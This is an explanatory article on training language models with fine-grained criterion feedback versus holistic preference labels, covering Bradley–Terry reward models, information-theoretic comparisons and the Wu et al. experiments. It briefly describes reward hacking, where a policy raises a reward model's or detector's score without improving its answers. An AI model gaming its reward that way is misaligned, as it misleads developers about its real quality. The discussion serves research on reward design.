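# Fine-grained criterion feedback and holistic preference labels as training signals for AI models

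## Holistic and fine-grained feedback, and how each becomes a reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train them further on judgments of their answers. A holistic label is one verdict on a whole answer, usually that it is better or worse than another answer to the same question. Fine-grained feedback consists of separate verdicts on named qualities of the answer, on its parts, or on both. Researchers compare the two to find out which teaches a model more for the same effort and which gives developers more control over what the model learns.

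*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a model asked to name the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. It replies in four sentences. The first says that the atmosphere is a layer of gases that gravity holds in place. The other three rank nitrogen first, oxygen second and carbon dioxide third. The last sentence is wrong, because argon is third.

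Suppose an annotator compares this answer with another that names argon, and prefers the other. The label records only that the four-sentence answer lost. An annotator using Wu and colleagues' scheme would mark the first sentence as irrelevant, because nobody asked what an atmosphere is, mark the fourth as false, and note that argon is missing. The unmarked sentences about nitrogen and oxygen also provide information, because the annotator checked them and found nothing wrong. The preference label applies to the whole answer, including those two correct sentences.

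### The ordinary pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on holistic labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its usual form to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first tune a model on example exchanges (about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe) so that it can answer questions. Then, for each of many new prompts, they sample two or more answers from the model and ask annotators which is better.

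Those choices train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with one small layer added, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests, links scores to choices. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

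Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two answers equally, 0.05 when it puts the chosen answer 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it puts that answer 3 points behind. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the reward model currently ranks incorrectly.

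The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no probability, so the scale has no natural zero, and a win means only that the annotator preferred one answer to another. Lambert points out that all the answers may be incorrect, in which case the annotator picks the least bad one. A fine-grained mark such as "sentence four is false" doesn't depend on the other answers.

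In the last step the model under training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The second term measures how far the policy's word probabilities have drifted from where they began, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Developers charge that price because the reward model is only a stand-in for the annotators. Under enough pressure a policy finds answers that raise the score without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking.

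### Which words earned the reward

RLHF gives one reward per answer. In Wu and colleagues' notation, every token (a word or a piece of one) gets zero except the last, which gets the whole score. The policy chose each token in turn, so the algorithm needs a way to work out which choices to encourage, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

The simplest algorithms hardly attempt it. REINFORCE and GRPO, both widely used, give every token in an answer the same credit, as Zhang (2026) explains in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. If the answer about gases scores below average, the update pushes down "nitrogen" along with "carbon dioxide". Training still works because "nitrogen" also appears in answers that score above average, so the undeserved penalties cancel out, but this takes many samples. PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, adds a second network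 that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. A drop in that estimate at "carbon dioxide" would place the penalty near the right words. But the network learns from the same whole-answer scores, and Zhang reports that the quality of its estimates is still debated.

Credit is harder to assign in longer outputs. Spreading it equally is crude but workable for answers of around 500 tokens, which were typical of early RLHF. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In one set-up that Zhang cites, software agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a task fails and the only reward comes at the end, a wrong action in the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

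A similar problem arises one stage earlier, when the reward model is trained. The preference for the argon answer doesn't show whether the annotator cared about correct facts, brevity or tone, so the reward model has to infer this from many other pairs. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that enter models this way. Fine-grained marks can help at both stages because they show which quality is at fault and where.

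Wu and colleagues turned their error annotations into rewards by training one reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gives each clause +1 for no error or −1 for an error, the factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. Each score is multiplied by a weight and given to the policy as a reward at the end of the clause, sentence or answer it covers. In the main runs, the weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

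It is worth working this through for the answer about gases, leaving completeness aside and assuming that the reward models judge correctly. The fourth sentence is on topic and false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The opening sentence is irrelevant and true, so it earns −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. The false sentence loses reward exactly where it should, but the padding comes out ahead. Whether a true and useless sentence pays depends on the weights, and a person has to choose them. (A weighted sum is also only one possible aggregation, the general name for a rule that turns several verdicts into one reward.)

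### Several ways to be finer

When Wu and colleagues replaced comparisons with error marks, they changed at least two things at once: the number of qualities judged and the amount of text each judgment covers. Many later studies do the same, and their results are hard to interpret unless one separates the changes.

A criterion is one stated quality or requirement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the use of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging an answer. They separate criteria that ask "how much", such as clarity on a scale from 1 to 5, from criteria that ask only "whether", such as whether the answer names three gases. A quality rated on a scale also goes by the name of attribute. A segment is a part of an answer that gets its own label, for instance a sentence or a step of reasoning. Chen and colleagues treat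 fineness of criteria and fineness of segments as independent axes, and the answer about gases shows why:

| | One overall verdict | A verdict for each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole answer** | Worse than the other answer | Easy to follow: yes. Names the right three gases: no. |
| **Each sentence** | Sentence 4 is bad | Sentence 1 is irrelevant. Sentence 4 is false. |

A checklist for a finished answer belongs in the top right cell. Marking each line of a mathematical solution right or wrong belongs in the bottom left, because it judges each small part of the answer by the same standard.

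Feedback can also grow finer in strength. Instead of naming a winner, annotators can record how clearly it won, and Lambert describes scales of five and eight points for this. Most teams then discard the extra detail and keep only the winner. Meta kept it when training Llama 2, by subtracting a margin inside the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In Lambert's example, annotators rate one answer 5 and the other 2, so the margin is $m = 3$. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, the loss is now as large as the ordinary loss for a tie, whereas without the margin it would be close to zero. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale. Even when a label records the strength of a preference, it is still a single judgment of the whole answer and doesn't show which quality or sentence decided it.

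Annotators can also give written reasons. Wu and colleagues' annotators also wrote a corrected version of each answer. Written reasons can cover almost anything, including faults that nobody thought to list, but they aren't numbers, so a developer has to convert them into a reward or example answers before using them in training.

Fine-grained rewards do not require fine-grained labels. *SCAR* (2025) divides the single score for a whole answer among its segments using the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint payoff according to each player's contribution. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each segment and is trained by fitting the combined scores to ordinary preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Neither method uses human labels for individual segments. Since *SCAR* still reports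 faster training and higher final rewards than the usual once-per-answer reward, a gain from finer-grained rewards is weak evidence that finer-grained labels would help. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that finer-grained rewards are not always better, and criticises most of this work for pursuing ever smaller units without settling which size of unit carries meaning and keeps training stable.

The form of a label is separate from who supplies it. Either a person or a judge (a language model that compares answers or checks them against criteria) can supply the labels in any cell of the table. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. An experiment that replaces human comparisons with a judge's checklist changes both the labeller and the form of the label, so any improvement in the model can't be attributed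 to the form alone.

### Measuring effort and control

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns per unit of effort. Studies measure effort in labels, annotator minutes, training steps or judge calls (which here include queries to a reward model), and which method is more efficient can depend on the measure.

In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, annotators needed about six minutes per question for either type of feedback. In that time, they either compared four answers in all six possible pairings or marked the errors in a single answer. The two types of feedback are therefore about equal when measured by annotation time, but the comparisons covered four times as many answers.

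In a second experiment, on reducing toxic language, the same group compared a reward after every sentence with a single reward at the end. Both versions took their scores from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. Toxicity fell in fewer training steps with the sentence rewards, but that version had to query the detector once per sentence instead of once per answer. Because the experiment used no new labels from annotators, it doesn't show which kind of label is a better use of their time.

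Labels also differ in price. Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a label from an AI system at under a cent. Human labelling is limited by annotators' time, while an AI judge can give many more verdicts. None of the four counts includes the work of deciding which errors to mark in each new task, which Wu and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

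Controllability is the degree to which a designer can change one behaviour by a chosen amount without changing others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) gives exact measures of miscalibration and side effects. The paper studies requests to rewrite a text, but the same geometry applies when a designer changes a reward. It represents each text as a point whose coordinates are qualities such as reading difficulty and formality, scaled from 0 to 1, and each request as a move in some direction. Miscalibration is the error along that direction, divided by the length of the requested move. Side effects are measured as the part of the actual move perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the length of the actual move.

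Suppose a user asks for text that is harder to read by 0.4 and no more formal, and the model raises both qualities by 0.3. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which is fairly low. The text moved a straight-line distance of 0.42, and the unwanted change in formality was 0.3, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. Chang and colleagues measured about the same median side-effect score, across four qualities, for the best model in the Llama 3 family. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but were little better at leaving other qualities unchanged.

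Measuring only one half invites trouble. Chang and colleagues trained a small Llama model with three different rewards, using just reading difficulty and formality as the qualities:

| Reward used in training | Mean miscalibration | Mean side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy along the requested direction only | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Absence of side effects only | 1.46 | 0.03 |
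| Total error | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The starting model's side effects were low partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which causes no side effects but also ignores the request.

A large part of the appeal of separate criteria is that a designer can adjust the weight on each one, but changing one weight can also affect performance on the other criteria. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance, answers became shorter and more relevant. They also became less complete and less accurate, because the relevance model penalised background material that had contained many of the correct facts.

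## How much one label tells the learner

A judgment about which of two answers is better has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and so does a judgment about which is more accurate. Finer labels are therefore not automatically more useful. Their value depends on what the learner needs to find out and how well annotators can judge it.

### One criterion inside an overall verdict

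Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of verdict in an appendix to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a paper on training models against a rubric. They call the analysis informal, but the algebra is exact given its modelling assumptions.

Suppose that quality is a weighted sum of $K$ criteria, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that add up to 1. Take two answers to the same prompt and write $\Delta_k$ for the first answer's lead over the second on criterion $k$ (negative if it trails). Its overall lead is

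$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

An annotator who compares the answers on criterion $m$ alone prefers the first with the Bradley–Terry probability $p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$. Here $\beta$ is the annotator's judging precision, not the drift penalty it stood for in RLHF. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of comparisons when $\beta = 1$ and 88 per cent when $\beta = 2$. A holistic comparison uses the overall lead $\Delta$ in the same formula, which gives $p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta)$.

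Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about an unknown quantity, in this case $\Delta_m$. It is high when a small change in the lead shifts the probability of the label by a lot, compared with how random the label is anyway. For a label with two outcomes and probability $p$, the formula is

$$I = \frac{(dp/d\Delta_m)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

With $n$ independent labels, the best estimate of the lead has a variance of about $1/(nI)$. If each label carries half the information, the learner needs twice as many to reach the same variance.

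Write $v$ for the denominator $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the outcome is a coin toss. In the criterion comparison, the slope $dp/d\Delta_m$ is $\beta v_{\text{crit}}$. In the holistic comparison, the lead on criterion $m$ counts only after multiplication by its weight, so the slope is $\beta w_m v_{\text{hol}}$. Putting both into the formula gives

$$I_{\text{crit}} = \beta^2 v_{\text{crit}}, \qquad I_{\text{hol}} = \beta^2 w_m^2 v_{\text{hol}}$$

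$$\frac{I_{\text{hol}}}{I_{\text{crit}}} = w_m^2 \cdot \frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}$$

When the answers are nearly equal, both probabilities are close to one half, the last fraction is close to 1, and the ratio is about $w_m^2$. With five equally weighted criteria, the ratio is about 1/25, so a developer who wants to know which answer is more accurate would need about 25 holistic labels to learn as much as from one accuracy label.

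The square arises because the number of comparisons needed to detect an edge over chance is inversely proportional to the square of that edge. If one answer leads by 1 on accuracy and the other four criteria are tied, it wins 73 per cent of accuracy comparisons but only 55 per cent of holistic ones (with $\beta = 1$). With holistic labels, the learner therefore has to detect an edge of 5 points instead of 23. That is about one fifth the size, so it takes about 25 times as many comparisons to detect.

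The exact ratio varies, and Motwani and colleagues also derive bounds on it. For five equal criteria, the bounds run from about 1/69 to 1/9 as long as both probabilities stay between 10 and 90 per cent. Outside that range, the holistic label can be the more informative one. An answer with an accuracy lead of 5 wins 99.3 per cent of accuracy comparisons, so nearly every label is the same and the labels hardly show whether the lead is 5 or 6. The same answer wins 73 per cent of holistic comparisons, which makes a holistic label about 1.2 times as informative about the size of the lead. Lopsided comparisons still work very well for a learner that only needs to know which answer is ahead. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that a reward with large margins between answers is easier to learn.

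The formula also treats the leads on the other four criteria as fixed. Motwani and colleagues point out that this favours the holistic label. A learner doesn't know those leads. An overall lead of 0.2 could come from a lead of 1 on accuracy and four ties, or from a lead of 0.2 on every criterion. Both produce 55 per cent, so no number of extra holistic labels on that pair of answers would distinguish the two cases.

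However, good qualities tend to occur together, which makes a holistic label more informative. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports scores on five rubric criteria for 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Even the least related pair, correct data and usable format, had a correlation of 0.45, and the paper concludes that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying factors. If a lead of 1 on accuracy usually came with leads of 0.45 on the other four criteria, the overall lead would be 0.56 instead of 0.2. The squared factor would then be about 0.31, compared with 0.04 (one twenty-fifth) for criteria that vary independently, although the unpredictable part of the other four leads would offset some of this gain.

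### The same budget spent two ways

Developers often care about criteria only as a means to overall quality. Motwani and colleagues don't analyze that case. The following calculation is original to this text, but it uses their model and again assumes nearly equal answers.

Suppose there is money for $n$ labels. If all of them are holistic, each carries $\beta^2/4$ of information about the overall lead, so the variance of the estimate is about $4/(n\beta^2)$. If the developer splits them evenly over $K$ criteria, each criterion gets only $n/K$ labels and its lead has a variance of $4K/(n\beta^2)$. The overall lead is the average of the $K$ separate leads, and averaging independent estimates divides the variance by $K$:

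$$\frac{1}{K^2} \cdot K \cdot \frac{4K}{n\beta^2} = \frac{4}{n\beta^2}$$

With 500 labels, five criteria and $\beta = 1$, the two plans have exactly the same variance, 0.008. Each accuracy label gives 25 times as much information about accuracy as a holistic label does, but there are only 100 accuracy labels, and accuracy is only a fifth of what the developer wants to know.

Splitting labels across criteria can also be worse than using holistic labels. If one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, an even split doubles the variance, because it puts four fifths of the labels on criteria that make up two fifths of the score. Splitting the labels in proportion to the weights brings the variance back down to the holistic level, but no lower.

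The split plan does even worse when the two answers have opposite strengths. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one answer leads by 3 on accuracy while the other leads by 3 on clarity. The answers are level overall, which is where a holistic comparison is most informative, but each criterion comparison favours the answer that leads on that criterion 95 per cent of the time. The split plan therefore has about 5.5 times the variance of the holistic one.

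The model behind this last result seems optimistic about people. It assumes that an annotator can weigh a large difference in accuracy against a large difference in clarity as reliably as they can notice a small difference in either. If weighing qualities against each other is itself hard, $\beta$ is lower for holistic comparisons, and the two kinds of label are no longer tied.

### More precise judgments, or several for the price of one

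The variance of the split plan is inversely proportional to the square of the annotators' precision. If annotators judge single criteria twice as precisely as whole answers, the variance falls to a quarter, and 125 criterion labels are as informative as 500 holistic ones. If they judge criteria half as precisely, the split plan needs four times as many labels.

Some criteria are hard to judge even when they are named. Motwani and colleagues contrast whether a health answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, which a judge can more or less check, with whether a story has a clear plot. Human raters disagree about many criteria of the second kind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared individual raters' scores with the rounded average of the other raters' scores on six sets of essays, dialogues and answers, mostly on graded criteria. The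 two matched 51 to 73 per cent of the time. These figures depend on how many levels each scale has, and there is no comparable figure for overall verdicts, so they don't show which kind of judgment is more precise, but they are a reason to measure the precision of criterion labels rather than assume it.

The tie also breaks if labels cost less when collected together. Someone who has just read two answers can perhaps compare them on five criteria in little more time than it takes to pick a winner. If $n$ readings yield $n$ labels on every criterion, each estimated lead has a variance of $4/(n\beta^2)$, and averaging over the $K$ criteria reduces the overall variance to $4/(Kn\beta^2)$. With five criteria, the developer gets five times the information for the same money.

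Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for a judge that scores a single answer against a rubric. They assume that the judge's error on each criterion averages zero, has the same variance $\tau^2$, and is independent of its errors on the others. The noise in the weighted total is then

$$\tau^2 \sum_k w_k^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

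where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. Ten equal criteria count as ten. If one of the ten carries half of the total weight and the others share the rest, they count as only 3.6, because most of the noise now comes from one verdict. The comparison with a single holistic score also assumes that the holistic score is about as noisy as one criterion score.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $K$ equally weighted verdicts are worth only

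$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. Nine divided by $1 + 8 \times 0.391$ is 2.18, so the panel was worth about two judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. That panel had several judges answering one question, but the arithmetic is the same for one judge answering several.

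Errors on different criteria are likely to be correlated. Researchers who study exam marking have long known that a rater's general impression of an essay influences the separate marks for grammar, argument and so on, which they call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for this effect in 12 language models that graded student essays. Sub-scores from a single call shared a common impression, and asking for each in a separate call halved the effect. The models did not show a clearly stronger halo effect than trained human raters. If, for example, the errors on five criteria have a correlation of 0.25 with one another, the five verdicts count as 2.5 independent ones. Halving the correlation to 0.125 raises that number to 3.3.

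Judging each criterion in a separate call gives up part of the saving from judging them together, but the loss is modest for AI judges. Rao and Callison-Burch note that one request per criterion multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. A human annotator would lose much more of the saving if they had to return fresh to the same two answers once for each of five criteria.

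The table compares these cases for five equal criteria and nearly equal answers. Every row except the third uses $\beta = 1$.

| Plan | Variance of the estimated overall lead |
|---|---|
| 500 holistic labels | 0.0080 |
| 100 labels on each of five criteria | 0.0080 |
| The same split, with criteria judged twice as precisely | 0.0020 |
| 500 readings with five labels each, independent errors | 0.0016 |
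| 500 readings with five labels each, error correlation 0.25 | 0.0032 |

Even in a perfect bundle, the extra labels help only if they bear on the decision. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a learner that samples options to find the best ones, and ask how much it gains by seeing all $M$ qualities of a sampled option instead of one quality of its choice. Assuming independent Gaussian noise, they prove that the reduction in samples needed ranges from none to a factor of $M$. The reduction can be $M$-fold when a change in any quality could change which options count as best. There is no reduction when the first quality determines which options are best and the rest only break ties, because a learner that picks its own measurements would measure only the first quality. A rubric in which one safety criterion overrides all the others is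 close to the second case.

### Graded labels, and what a forced choice hides

Annotators can also give more information per comparison by saying how much better the winner is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of such labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They turn each label into a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", and train the reward model to match it. Their only assumption about annotators is that the labels are right on average, so if 80 per cent of people would prefer the first answer, the mean label must be 0.8 whichever scale the annotators use.

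Under that assumption, a finer scale reduces noise. With only two options, 80 per cent of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 0.16. With a "same" option, annotators could produce the same mean by answering "better" 60 per cent of the time and "same" 40 per cent of the time, and the variance would be 0.06. The third option also lets annotators label a true tie exactly instead of picking a side at random.

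Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than two-way labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value means performance on the training data is a better guide to performance on new data. The theorem doesn't give the size of any reduction.

In experiments with two small models, most of the gain from finer labels came from adding a tie option. On RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons from outside the training data, a Llama model with one billion parameters picked the right answer 76.7 per cent of the time after training on two-way labels, 80.2 per cent with three levels and 81.0 per cent with five. A Gemma model with two billion parameters improved from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent with three levels and gained almost nothing more from five. Accuracy on data like the training set barely changed.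 However, a large reward model generated all these labels, and the experimenters sampled them in a way that guaranteed the correct averages. Human annotators may use "slightly better" in ways that break this assumption, which could partly explain why Meta saw so little benefit from its margins at scale. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would agree.

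Two-way labels alone can't show why annotators are evenly divided, however many labels a developer buys. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of answers on which anonymous annotators split evenly. The annotators might all be guessing, half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all of them might have chosen "neither" if the form had allowed it. The labels look identical in all three cases. Asking the same annotator twice reveals firm disagreement, and letting annotators abstain reveals when they would have chosen "neither", but distinguishing all three cases requires both.

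Criterion labels can explain some of this disagreement. For example, three annotators might each care about only one criterion, either accuracy, clarity or brevity. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. In holistic comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data settles on the closest preferences that scores can express. Here, if annotators compare every pair equally often, all three answers get the same score. Equal scores may be a fair average of the group, but the reward model has learned nothing about which answer suits which annotator. Labels on the three criteria would have given it a consistent ranking for each.

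### Comparisons lose little against scores

Many fine-grained schemes also replace comparisons with scores or marks on single answers. This change might itself help, because a comparison gives only the sign of a noisy difference between two answers.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and tries to lose as little as possible compared with always choosing the best. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies a version in which the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one won. Earlier guarantees for this setting included a penalty factor $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and already exceeds 22,000 when rewards run from −5 to 5. The factor comes from the same $p(1-p)$ that appears in the Fisher information, where $p$ is the probability that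 one option beats the other. When a comparison is lopsided, its outcome is nearly certain and reveals little about the size of the difference. The paper shows that guarantees for this setting need not include the penalty.

The algorithm picks pairs of options that look good and whose difference is still uncertain. As it improves, it increasingly compares strong options with one another. These comparisons are close to ties, where each label is most informative. The main term of the loss then provably no longer contains $\kappa$ and grows at the same rate as if the learner had observed rewards directly.

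The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the rewards are bounded and belong to a known family of functions, and that the learner chooses its own pairs. A developer who trains on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't meet the last condition. The penalty factor also remains in a secondary term of the bound. For rewards that are linear in ten features and range from −5 to 5, this term stays larger than the main one until about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm outperformed existing methods in simulations of 2,000 rounds. The theory gives no reason to think that comparisons are inherently wasteful, so if marks on single answers beat holistic comparisons in an experiment, the switch from comparing to scoring is not enough to explain the result.

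### Where finer labels should win

The calculations yield four testable conditions that favour finer labels. The clearest is that the target is one criterion, such as fewer false statements, rather than overall quality. A study that measures success on the same criterion it labelled tests finer labels under the most favourable conditions, and its result may not carry over to overall preference.

Finer labels should also work better than holistic ones if the criteria are easier to judge than whole answers. A study could test whether they are easier by collecting repeated judgments of the same answers for both kinds of label.

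A third condition is that labels collected together take little effort for the information they give, which depends on how long annotation takes as well as on whether the labels' errors are correlated. Wu and colleagues' error marks did not meet this condition, since marking one answer took as long as comparing four.

Criterion feedback also requires the designer to know the right criteria and roughly the right weights. Suppose five criteria matter equally, but the designer lists only four. Two answers tie on those four, and one leads by 1 on the fifth, so its true overall lead is 0.2. The estimate from the four listed criteria will be zero, however many labels the designer collects. Holistic labels capture the fifth criterion as long as annotators respond to it, even if nobody wrote it down. With $\beta = 1$, the typical error of an estimate from holistic labels is about 0.2 after 100 labels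 and 0.02 after 10,000.

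## Marking errors inside long answers

Much of the later work on fine-grained feedback builds on the 2023 experiments by Wu and colleagues, the source of the answer about gases. Their models, GPT-2 and T5, had fewer than a billion parameters and are far behind current models, so the absolute scores hardly matter now, but the comparisons still do. The toxicity experiment changes only when the reward is given, while the question-answering experiment changes almost everything about the label at once.

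### A reward at the end of each segment

Each type of error has its own reward model. Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score for segment $j$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that type of error. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 everywhere else, so each segment earns its reward once. The final term is the drift penalty for choosing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and it applies at every token. Ordinary RLHF is the special case with one reward model and one segment, the whole answer.

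Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's answer has two sentences. The first states that water takes longer to boil there, which is false. The second gives as the reason that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, which is true. Both are relevant. Without the drift penalty, the rewards are:

| | Relevance (weight 0.3) | Factuality (weight 0.5) | Completeness (weight 0.3) | Reward |
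|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| End of sentence 2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

In the same illustration, a holistic reward model gives the whole answer −0.35 at its last token. The fine-grained rewards have the opposite sign, adding up to +0.9 even though the answer gets the question wrong. But they would total 1.9 if the first sentence were true, and the one-point difference is applied at that sentence.

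The timing of rewards also affects how far back PPO has to pass credit. PPO credits each token using the prediction errors that come after it, meaning the gaps between how the answer turns out and what the second network had estimated. If there is no other discounting, an error $n$ tokens later is multiplied by $\lambda^n$. After a search over settings, Wu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.99$ with holistic rewards and $\lambda = 0.95$ with fine-grained ones. An error 100 tokens later keeps 37 per cent of its size at 0.99 but only 0.6 per cent at 0.95, so at the lower value a single reward at the end of a long answer would barely affect the opening words. Rewards at the end of each sentence make the lower value workable because credit has fewer tokens to cross.

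The formula can also favor longer answers, because every true and relevant sentence adds at least 0.8 to the reward. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons), so a relevant sentence with two commas can receive the relevance reward three times. Little besides the relevance model discourages padding, and a result below shows what happens without it.

### The same scorer, used more often

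In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 wrote up to 48 tokens to continue prompts from the web that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a toxicity detector, scored the text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The holistic reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. The reward for each sentence was the score of the text before that sentence was added minus the score after.

For example, suppose a text scores 0.1 after its first sentence, 0.6 after its second and 0.5 after its third, and that an empty text scores zero. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The holistic reward is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The two totals always differ by 1, because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum. Adding a constant doesn't change which texts earn more than others, so both versions favour the same finished texts. They differ only in when the reward arrives, whereas most comparisons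 in this field change more than one thing at once.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores over the prompts. They also roughly checked fluency by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a larger version of GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
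| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level rewards reduced measured toxicity by 58 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the holistic reward. Diversity of wording hardly changed. GeDi and DExperts, two earlier methods that steer the model as it generates text, reached toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, but with perplexities above 22.

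Toxicity fell much faster with sentence rewards, while perplexity stayed low. However, the learning curves show progress only against training steps, and the extra calls to the detector offset some of the gain. A 48-token text has room for perhaps two or three sentences, so each text probably needed two or three times as many calls as scoring the whole text once. The extra calls matter to developers who pay for each one, but those with a free scorer can ignore them.

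The two versions also used different penalties for drifting from the initial model, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the holistic reward. Wu and colleagues found that a higher penalty lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so some of the gap in toxicity could come from the sentence version's lower penalty. This probably explains little of the result, because they searched the same range of settings for both versions and aimed for similar perplexity, and the sentence version still produced the more fluent text. A more basic limitation is that Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final grades, so a policy that had learned to exploit Perspective's errors would have scored just as well.

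### Three types of error

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. They first tuned T5 on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen from about 70 by a qualifying test, judged the tuned model's answers to about 2,800 other questions. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also listed information missing from the answer as a whole.

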